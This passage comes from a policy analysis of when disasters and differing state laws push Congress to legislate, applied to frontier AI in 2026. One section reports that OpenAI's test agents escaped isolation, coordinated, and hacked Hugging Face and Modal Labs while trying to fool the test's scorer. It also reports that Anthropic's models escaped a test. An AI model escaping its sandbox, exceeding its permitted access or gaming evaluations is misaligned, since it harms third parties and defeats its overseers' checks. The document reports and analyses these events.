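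Even so, negotiators from the two chambers made little progress for months. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, thought that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might prod them to agree. Two months later Congress approved the final text, by 99–0 in the Senate and 360–0 in the House, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on August 18, 1990, according to a timeline from NOAA, the federal oceans agency. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, also credit three other spills that occurred within a single 24-hour period. The law took almost 17 months to enact, even though both parties, the industry and environmental groups had all agreed on the need for one, as Greenwire reporter Mulkern later observed.

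**WorldCom, 2002.** The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill the following April. A stronger bill from Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, cleared committee on June 18 despite resistance from the accounting profession. A week later, while that bill was awaiting a Senate vote, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97–0 on July 15. The resulting Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a new board to oversee auditors and made executives certify their companies' accounts, passed the House 423–3 and the Senate 99–0. President George W. Bush signed it on July 30, 35 days after WorldCom's announcement and almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

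**Colonial Pipeline, 2021.** On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a system that carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel after criminals attacked the company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Drivers in the Southeast queued for gasoline. In 2020, a government commission had recommended a national law on reporting cyberattacks, but members of Congress wrote the main bills only after the attack. Companies objected to a proposed 24-hour reporting deadline, and the sponsors extended it to 72 hours.

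Negotiators dropped the cyberattack-reporting measure from the annual defense bill in December 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then raised fears of further cyberattacks, and Congress attached the measure to a large spending bill that passed the Senate 68–31. President Biden signed it on March 15, 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline shut down. Once the government's detailed rules take effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law does not require them to improve their defenses.

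The median time from event to law in these five cases is about eight and a half months, counting from WorldCom rather than Enron. In each case, the president signed the law during the same two-year Congress in which the event occurred. This was true even for thalidomide and WorldCom, where the stories broke in the summer before a midterm election, but in both cases the sponsors already had well-advanced bills.

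### Disasters that did not

A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. It was the most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant, but it did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss this accident before Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the Exxon Valdez spill. Nuclear companies could argue that their backup systems had worked.

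After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Congress left the system of nuclear regulation in place. The House rejected a moratorium on new construction permits, and in 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for violations and pressed for better emergency plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had broad authority, and it paused new operating licenses and ordered changes at existing plants. The nuclear companies set up their own body to inspect each other's plants.

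Congress changed nuclear law more before the Three Mile Island accident than after it. In 1974, five years before the accident, it split up the agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones found that the American nuclear industry's political protection had collapsed by that year, though people often say the accident destroyed the industry.

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote a compromise to extend background checks to more gun sales. It received 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. President Obama was limited to executive actions.

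Nine years later, Congress did act after a very similar event. A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, on May 24, 2022, and a gun law took effect 32 days later. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded mental health services. Negotiators won more than 60 votes in the Senate by seeking a narrower law, without the broader background checks that had failed in 2013.

**Deepwater Horizon, 2010.** An explosion on an oil rig leased by BP killed 11 workers on April 20, 2010. The well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days, and the spill was many times larger than the Exxon Valdez spill. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. The House expanded an existing bill on energy leasing to tighten drilling safety rules and remove a $75 million cap on companies' liability for economic damage. The House passed the bill 209–193 in July, but the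 Senate never voted on it. Oil companies and senators from oil states, including some Democrats, argued that unlimited liability would drive smaller firms out of the Gulf.

Much of the response came from outside Congress. Under pressure from the White House, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. The Interior Department temporarily halted deepwater drilling, broke up the agency that had overseen the rig, and issued new safety rules. In 2012, Congress passed a law directing most of the resulting water-pollution fines to the Gulf states. The law helped repair the damage but put no new safety duty on drillers.

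In 2017, hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had failed to fix a known software flaw. Bills to set a national rule for data breaches had been stalled for more than a decade. Seven weeks after Equifax disclosed the breach, the Senate voted 51–50 to repeal a regulation that would have made it easier for consumers to join lawsuits against financial companies. In 2018 Congress helped people protect themselves by making it free to freeze their credit files, but it did not give credit-reporting companies a new general duty to keep data secure. Federal agencies and states later reached a settlement with Equifax worth at least $575 million.

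**Cambridge Analytica, 2018.** In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress for two days. Technology companies said they would accept a federal privacy law, but bills stalled over disagreements about the terms. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier agreement with the agency. Most of the users suffered no visible injury, and some may never have known their data was involved.

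### What separates the two groups?

| Event | Identifiable victims | Clear culprit | Ready bill | Industry | Could an agency act without a new law? | Time to a safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Had settled most disputes | Only on a technicality | 8½ months |
| Thalidomide | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes | Yes | Opposed, then won concessions | Yes, it had blocked sales | Under 3 months |
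| Exxon Valdez | Fishing towns and wildlife | Yes | Yes | Accepted the need for a law | Not on liability | 17 months |
| WorldCom | Workers and shareholders | Yes | Yes | Accountants opposed, then lost support | Partly | 5 weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline | No | Foreign criminals | No | Accepted a milder version | Yes, for pipelines | 10 months |
| Three Mile Island | No | Disputed | No | Defended its safety record | Yes | Minor changes only |
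| Sandy Hook | Yes | Yes | No | Gun groups opposed | To a limited extent | None |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Yes | Partly | Opposed | Yes | None |
| Equifax | Too many to picture | Yes | Yes | Divided over terms | Partly | Credit freezes only |
| Cambridge Analytica | Too many to picture | Yes | No | Divided over terms | Yes | None |
| **Does it separate the groups?** | Weakly | No | Fairly well | Best, but hard to judge in advance | Weakly | |

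A clear culprit does little to predict whether Congress will pass a law. BP, Equifax and Facebook were as easy to blame as Massengill and Exxon, but only the Massengill and Exxon disasters led to laws. Identifiable victims are a better predictor, since voters could not easily picture the victims of the Equifax and Facebook data scandals. But Congress passed a law after a gasoline shortage and none after 11 people died on the Deepwater Horizon or 26 died at Sandy Hook.

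An agency's existing powers can reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a law, as they did after Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, but they don't reliably prevent one. Congress passed a drug law after the thalidomide disaster even though the FDA had already kept the drug off the market. It also passed an auditing law after WorldCom's fraud came to light, when the Securities and Exchange Commission was already proposing its own board to oversee auditors. In May 2021 the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, but Congress wanted a rule that covered other industries too. An agency's action seems most likely to replace a law when it covers nearly all the companies that people are worried about. That would be easier for frontier AI than for most industries because there are so few developers.

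Congress more often passed a law after a disaster when a bill was already ready. Four of the five successes had one, compared with one of the five failures on a strict count. After years of debate, a bill's supporters and the objections to it are known, so its sponsors can move while people are still paying attention. But a ready bill can still stall, as happened after the Equifax breach. A disaster helps if it changes the minds of the people blocking the bill. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, House members no longer wanted to be seen weakening state spill laws for the oil industry. The Equifax breach gave neither side in the debate over breach laws much reason to give way.

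The industry's position best distinguishes the successes from the failures. In the successes, the affected companies had accepted a law, won concessions, or lost their allies in Congress. In most of the failures, organized opponents could still hold the 41 senators needed to block a bill, or the supporters of a law could not agree on one. But an industry's position is much easier to judge afterwards. In early June 2002, the accounting profession still looked capable of stopping Sarbanes's bill.

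### How far can these cases be trusted?

Scholars of regulation often say that new regulatory statutes follow crises. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, calls this a "commonplace assertion." The examples usually given are all crises that led to a law, so they don't show how often a crisis leads to none. For instance, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a law journal article, describes a pattern of crisis and response. It traces the Superfund cleanup law to contamination at Love Canal in New York, a chemical-reporting law to the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the oil spill law to the Exxon Valdez.

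Forgetting disasters that didn't lead to a law can make a forecast much too high. Suppose people remember every disaster that led to a law but only a quarter of those that did not. If they remember five of each, there were really 25 disasters, and the true rate is 20% instead of 50%. Nobody knows what share of the disasters without laws people actually remember. The table is split evenly because it compares well-known cases chosen from each kind, so the split should not be used as a base rate.

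Ten cases are also too few to prove that any feature matters. If a feature is present in five of the ten cases and has no connection with the outcome, 26 of the 252 ways to distribute it put at least four of the five among the successes, a chance of about 10%. If all five features in the table were independent and of this kind, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck would be about 42%. A ready bill was present in five cases, four of which were successes. The difference between the groups would also be much smaller if older gun and privacy proposals counted as ready bills. There are two better reasons to take this feature seriously: Kingdon predicted it before several of these disasters happened, and we can trace how sponsors used their bills.

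It is also hard to know what would have happened without the disaster. Ballentine writes that the sulfanilamide deaths "hastened" the 1938 law, and with most disputes already settled, Congress might well have passed one within a few years. But Kefauver's bill was in real trouble before thalidomide. Time's *Medicine*, published the week after Kennedy signed the bill, credited its passage to the national shock rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. For a forecast with a deadline, a disaster that makes a law pass two years earlier can matter as much as one that rescues a bill that would have failed.

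Laws that Congress writes after a disaster may suit that disaster better than the next one. The 1990 oil law, passed after a tanker hit a reef, sensibly required double hulls on new tankers, but it also set the $75 million liability cap for offshore rigs that became a problem after Deepwater Horizon. The 1962 drug law was mismatched even to its own disaster, because its main new requirement was proof that drugs work, while the trouble with thalidomide was that it wasn't safe. According to *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique of drug testing, thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. More tests on them would have missed the harm. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 in the decade after, although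 some of the drugs that no longer reached the market may have been useless.

A law on frontier AI could have the same problem. If the triggering event were a cyberattack, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress might require tests of a model's ability to hack but neglect its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. This would be less likely if sponsors had already drafted a bill with several kinds of catastrophe in mind. But sponsors in a hurry tend to drop provisions that delay passage, as Kefauver did with his price controls.

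## Why did the AI incidents of 2026 not produce a law before the midterms?

In the summer of 2026, Congress had the conditions for new legislation described in theories of focusing events: a sudden failure with a clear culprit, a second alarm soon afterwards, and several bills already written. Congress still left Washington to campaign for the November 3 elections without passing a frontier AI law.

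### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by setting tens of thousands of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to work on exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

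METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential material. The investigators had so many records that they used AI agents to read most of them, and they warned that the agents were often unreliable. The general scale of the attack is therefore more certain than the details.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13. On July 16, the company announced that an AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it admitted this publicly a day later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

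The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Anthropic announced that its own models had escaped a test and reached real computer systems; its announcement and OpenAI's came about a week apart. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the incidents fell far short of the July FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a catastrophe.

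The incidents were also weak evidence for the easiest part of that bill to pass, its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. OpenAI disclosed the attack about a day after it found the evidence, so the deadline would have changed little if the 72 hours run from discovery. OpenAI's failure was taking a week to notice the attack. Audits and outside verification might have exposed its poor monitoring beforehand, but those requirements are more expensive and controversial than incident reports.

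### A resignation gets the Senate's attention

In July, after the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. But the strongest push in the Senate came seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, in response to a resignation.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Some skeptics think AI companies talk up the dangers to make their products seem more powerful, but Coxon denied that his warning was marketing. He told Axios that he gave up money by leaving two months before his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his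 equity to leave the company*, 2026).

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. A similar message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and one from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centers in the meantime. Lichtenberg also points out that people often find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right. But several of his colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

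Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. He also arranged a closed briefing for members of Congress, and the speakers included Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators.

Coxon's resignation worked more like one of Kingdon's "accompaniments" than a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it harmed nobody but gave people a reason to see the summer's accidents as part of a trend. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made that connection when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. In their letter, obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), they wrote that the recent hacks had removed any lingering doubts about what swarms of agents could do. Sharma's February warning, which came before the accidents, had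 no comparable effect in Congress. That suggests the accidents mattered, although the data center backlash grew over the same months and could explain some of the change.

### The Senate talks stall

On September 10, it seemed that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The negotiators were Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. According to people familiar with the talks, Coxon's resignation was the main motivation, and the bill was the only realistic chance of an AI safety law before the midterms (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

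The negotiators could build on a related bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and had raised concerns publicly on September 9. By September 11 senators were disagreeing over how far the bill should go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), though it remained the most likely way for Congress to act that year.

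On September 15 Thune told reporters he was still working with Klobuchar but wasn't sure the bill would get any traction. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect a vote and mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities. Republican senators met for their policy lunch that day, and several told Roll Call they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Both Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he wanted to move forward and was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text, which meant any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session. Klobuchar had made government involvement in testing a condition of any deal, which suggests that she preferred no agreement to a weak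 one.

### Two attempts to skip the queue

While the talks were failing, two senators tried to pass narrower bills by unanimous consent.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act on September 16. It would require a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves, which makes it one of the mildest safety bills in Congress. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a broader bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably during the lame duck too. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to Kennedy's bill (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Paul said that it carried risks of its own and that Congress needed to understand AI better before regulating it (Bolt, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*, 2026, an opinion piece that takes Paul's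 side).

On September 29, the day his own talks were reported to have stalled, Cruz blocked the other attempt, a request by Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, that the Senate pass his bill to create an AI Safety Board. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. The Senate could therefore still pass bills that drew little opposition.

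One objection is enough to stop a request for unanimous consent, so these failures are weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for either bill. But Cruz's objection shows that he was willing to block one AI bill even though he wanted a different AI law.

### What Trump and Johnson objected to

President Trump set out his objections in posts on September 14. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would not stand in AI's way. He predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil or the internet.

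Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, which, if true, would leave little for a new law to add. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly applies to people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, and prosecutors would have trouble using that law to punish carelessness. Trump's June order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. The president can informally pressure companies that want government contracts and goodwill, but that power depends on who is president.

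House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry's talk of human extinction was overstated. He argued that companies worried about moving too fast could slow down voluntarily, but that a government moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

Johnson's warning about a moratorium applies best to Sanders's proposed pause. Most of the other bills would let development continue and delay a release only if a model seemed dangerous. But a company that must wait for approval still loses time to Chinese competitors, which American law can't bind.

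His suggestion that companies slow down on their own is weaker. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals. Coxon had complained about this race, and it was why the employees who signed the July letter wanted the government's help. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, took a position between the two. He rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, after which Congress could put some of them into law.

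Johnson could probably have blocked any Senate deal, because the Speaker can usually keep a bill off the House floor. He signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess lasting past Election Day. The Senate also expected to be away until after the election. News From The States, in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), judged on September 28 that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

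### Did executive action take the place of a law?

The Trump administration offered three substitutes for a statute: the June executive order, the voluntary framework for early access to models, and the companies' September commitments. Such measures can reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate, as the nuclear regulator's response did after Three Mile Island.

The timing limits how much the substitutes can explain. The June order came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it didn't prevent the attack. Senators were disagreeing over their bill by September 11, and on September 15 Johnson said he and Trump were still arranging the White House meeting with AI companies. The September commitments therefore didn't cause the split in the Senate. But they may have made it easier for Republicans to go home without a bill, because Republicans could tell voters that the companies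 had promised outside audits.

The voluntary framework had mixed effects on the push for a law. In August the White House described it to a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates for AI safety, from both left and right, asked the administration to release them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document. Supporters of a law could now argue that the public had no way to check what the government was asking of companies. Hawley, a Republican, said it was good that the administration was doing some informal testing, but he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

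### Which explanation fits best?

Four explanations are plausible: Congress ran out of time, the senators never agreed on a text, the president was opposed, or the harm was too small. All four can be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. Lack of time would no longer be an obstacle after the election, but the president's opposition could last until January 2029.

Congress had little time to pass a law before the midterms. The Senate left about three weeks after Coxon's post. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act became law 35 days after WorldCom's announcement, but the bill had already cleared a committee by then. Even OpenAI's admission, on July 21, came only 105 days before the election. Of the five disasters in the previous section that led to safety laws, only thalidomide and WorldCom did so within 105 days.

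The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence against the incident theory. If someone believed in July that the break-in had a 50% chance of eventually leading to a law, and three in five such laws take longer than 105 days, the absence of one by the midterms should lower that estimate to about 38% (0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5)). Five hand-picked cases are a poor guide to how quickly such laws usually pass, but any reasonable figure gives a modest drop. If this Congress ends in January without a law, that would be stronger evidence against the theory, because all five laws passed in the same Congress as the disaster.

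The calendar explains only part of the delay. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune could have published a draft during a recess, but they had not done so by early December, a month after the election. Kennedy also expected the lame duck session to pass no law. Senate leaders decide how to use scarce time, so Barrasso was partly choosing to put other business first.

Cruz blamed the lack of a bill text, which fits the dates, since the disagreements came out three days before Trump's posts. Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026) also found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. But negotiators often compromise when failure would hurt them enough, as the House did when it gave up its resistance to state oil spill laws after the Exxon Valdez spill. The lack of a text doesn't fully explain the September deadlock, because someone still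 had to decide that no deal was better than the one on offer.

President Trump's opposition could have made Republicans less willing to give ground, since they would have been angering their own president for a bill he might reject. His posts did not end the talks outright, as Thune and Cruz kept negotiating afterward, and he didn't have to threaten a veto because no bill came close to his desk. Solender notes that crises have produced most of the recent bipartisan laws, citing those on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns from 2021 and 2022, all of which President Biden supported.

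**Small harm.** The hacks exposed some data at technology companies, and most voters would not have noticed them. The Colonial Pipeline attack killed nobody either, but it left drivers queuing for gasoline, and a reporting law followed. A president would find it much harder to call the danger a hoax after an AI system had shut off fuel or killed people. Still, a warning with no new harm was enough to get Senate leaders negotiating. Greater harm seems to matter more for making opponents give way than for getting attention.

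Johnson's and Trump's opposition was probably enough to prevent a law before the midterms, and the incidents did too little harm for that opposition to hurt them politically. Even if the Senate had passed a bill, it would have needed a House vote, which Johnson showed no sign of allowing. A large bipartisan majority in the Senate might have changed his mind, but the Senate never passed a bill.

The negotiators' successive drafts would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If Republicans stopped making concessions after September 14, Trump's posts probably mattered a lot. If the two sides were already stuck on testing or state law before then and never moved, the disagreement was real and Trump was a secondary obstacle. An agreement during the lame duck session, with no new accident and no change in Trump's position, would show that the shortage of time mattered more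 than it now appears. After a larger accident, whether Johnson, Paul and Trump changed their positions would be more informative than new speeches from people who already supported a law, since those speeches would not add votes.

Some of that pressure may come from investigations of the July break-in. In September Hawley told OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, called the company's conduct "reckless", and asked it to answer 16 questions by October 1. California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

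The lawsuit could strengthen or weaken the case in Congress for a new law. OpenAI's published account leaves out the instructions it gave its agents, and a court could order the company to hand over such evidence. If the documents showed that staff had ignored warnings, an accident with few victims might look much worse. But if California won under existing law, opponents of a new statute could argue that the courts could already deal with careless developers.

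## When have differing state laws led industry to ask for federal rules?

Opponents of a frontier AI law had little to lose by waiting in September 2026, because without a deal companies faced no new federal duties. But waiting can hurt them when states pass their own laws. A company that would rather have no regulation may still prefer one federal law to a dozen state laws, and its lobbyists then start asking Congress to act.

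In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argue that Congress passed national air pollution laws in the 1960s, even though environmental groups were still poorly organized in Washington, partly because carmakers and soft coal producers wanted federal standards. Both industries faced state rules that were getting stricter and differed from one state to another.

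### How companies come to want a federal law

The process usually begins when a state regulates something that Congress has ignored. Other states follow with their own versions, and companies pay for separate designs, tests, labels or legal reviews where the rules differ. The companies then ask Congress to preempt the state rules. Members who want regulation can often block a bill that only preempts state rules, so the companies offer to accept federal requirements in exchange.

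DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, call it "defensive preemption" when industry responds to state laws by asking for federal rules. They add that state laws can also lead supporters of regulation to ask Congress for a law, because a few states acting alone can't solve a national problem. They call the point when both groups want a federal law the "regulatory sweet spot".

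Congress typically preempts state laws only when it replaces them with federal rules, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of earlier technologies. The federal rules can be light, though. In 1978 Congress cut back its own regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating airline rates, routes or services.

Suppose a company sells refrigerators in every state. Complying with each state's efficiency rule costs it $10 million a year, and complying with a strict federal rule that replaced them all would cost $60 million a year. The company should oppose the federal rule if fewer than six states have their own rules and support it if more than six do. With eight state rules, for example, it would pay $80 million a year, so the federal rule would save it $20 million.

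The company also has to guess what other states will do. Suppose three states have rules and seven more are considering them. If each of the seven has a 50% chance of adopting rules, the expected cost is $65 million a year ($30 million + 0.5 × $70 million), and the company should accept the federal rule now. If the chance is only 20%, the expected cost is $44 million, and the company should keep fighting.

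A company may also hope for preemption with no federal duty attached, which would cost it nothing. With eight state rules in force, a 30% chance of getting this would reduce its expected cost to $56 million (0.7 × $80 million), slightly less than the cost of the federal rule. With a 20% chance, the expected cost would be $64 million, and the company should accept the compromise. A company may therefore reject a compromise because it hopes for preemption alone, even if the state rules are costing it a lot.

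The calculation changes again if one refrigerator can satisfy every state. Suppose designing and building it costs an extra $45 million a year. The company will never pay more than that, however many states pass rules, so it has no reason to support a $60 million federal rule. It would want a federal rule only if the rule was weaker and cheaper than the state rules combined. When state rules differ only in strictness, one product can often satisfy them all by meeting the strictest. No single product can do so if one state requires what another forbids.

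Companies can also challenge state laws in court instead of turning to Congress. Federal law sometimes displaces state law without an explicit provision, and *Against Preemption* (Hills, 2007) describes a long dispute over how readily judges should infer this. A company that expects to win such a case has less reason to offer Congress concessions.

### Cars, 1965 and 1967

California was the first state to limit car exhaust. On June 17, 1964, a state board approved four exhaust-control devices, which triggered a requirement for most new cars from the 1966 model year onward, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*. Carmakers had already agreed to aim for a one-year delay.

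A week later the carmakers' representatives defended local control, telling a Senate subcommittee that smog was a local problem. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat, warned of a patchwork of state rules, asking whether they were going to manufacture 50 different cars for the 50 states. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that the carmakers called for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules.

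Congress passed the first federal law in October 1965, around the time the first cars covered by California's rule reached dealers. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) attributes the law's provision for national standards mainly to testimony from a health department official. Imagining himself as a carmaker facing different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania, he said, "You would go out of your mind". The Johnson administration therefore deserves some of the credit that the theory gives to industry.

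The 1965 law left it unclear whether states could keep their own standards. Federal officials then set limits for 1968 models that matched California's for larger engines but were looser for smaller ones. By 1967, California had adopted tighter limits for 1970, other states were preparing to follow, and manufacturers were openly asking for a single standard.

John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat close to the carmakers, proposed that federal rules override California's vehicle emissions standards. A House committee agreed, but the full House overwhelmingly restored California's exemption after the state's Republican and Democratic members of Congress fought for it together (Stanford's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle*). The law that President Johnson signed in November 1967 preempted every other state's standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver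 to set stricter ones.

Carmakers had wanted a single standard but ended up with two, one federal and one Californian. In 1977 Congress let other states copy California's rules exactly, and in 1990 it barred those states from doing anything that would require a "third vehicle", meaning one built to neither standard. Stanford reported that states using California's rules made up about a third of the car market by 2019.

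The industry wanted national uniformity but did not consistently support federal power. Dwyer (1995), in *The Practice of Federalism Under the Clean Air Act*, notes that carmakers later attacked a federal commission of northeastern states as a violation of state autonomy. The commission might have led to stricter rules.

### Appliances, 1987

In December 1984 California adopted new efficiency standards for refrigerators that would take effect in 1987 and tighten in 1992. Other states were setting standards too. The Reagan administration had tried to spare manufacturers from differing state rules by deciding that most appliances needed no federal standard, which would have made it harder for states to set their own. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 1985.

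The manufacturers could no longer get preemption without accepting national standards, so they negotiated with the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had won the case. The two sides agreed on national standards that would displace most state ones. Congress passed their bill in October 1986, but President Reagan vetoed it after Congress had adjourned, saying that it interfered with the market and with consumers' choices.

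Supporters reintroduced the bill in January. The Senate passed it 89–6, easily enough to override a veto, and Reagan signed it on March 17, 1987, less than five months after he had rejected it. He could see that Congress would probably override another veto, and industry support made it harder for him to argue that he was protecting business.

The first federal refrigerator standard took effect in 1990 and was weaker than the one California had planned for 1992. But Congress said California could enforce its tougher rule from 1993 if the Energy Department did not finish updating the federal standard by January 1990. The department met the deadline.

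The food industry struck a similar bargain over nutrition labels in 1990. Manufacturers had asked for preemption in the late 1980s, when many states began considering labeling bills. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that the first Bush administration was skeptical until Congress wrote strict national rules that states could enforce but not change.

### Spam, 2003

On September 23, 2003, California passed a law banning companies from sending advertising emails to people who had not agreed to receive them. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. More than 30 states already had spam laws, but most were milder.

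Email senders usually can't tell which state an address belongs to, so a company anywhere in the country risked being sued by Californians. The Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act 97–0 a month after California's governor signed the state law. President George W. Bush signed the final version on December 16, and it took effect the day California's law would have.

The federal law was much weaker. Companies could email anyone until that person asked them to stop, and recipients could not sue. States kept only their rules against false or deceptive messages and their general laws that were not specific to email. Congress had been considering spam bills for years and the main one was already written, so California's deadline probably sped up a law that was coming anyway.

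### Genetically modified food, 2016

In May 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food made with genetically modified ingredients, starting July 1, 2016. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that food companies feared widespread state action more than Vermont's law alone. Companies could have stopped selling in Vermont, which has only about 650,000 people, but Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would take effect if enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states had pending bills or ballot initiatives.

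The companies first sought a federal law that would override state labeling laws and make labels voluntary. The House passed such a bill in 2015, but in March 2016 it won only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Several large companies then announced that they would label their products nationwide to comply with Vermont's law. In June negotiators agreed on mandatory disclosure, which companies could provide through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Senate passed the compromise 63–30, and President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

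Vermont's requirement ended immediately, while companies did not have to comply with the federal one until 2022. Even so, they had to accept a duty they had opposed for years.

### Chemicals, 2016

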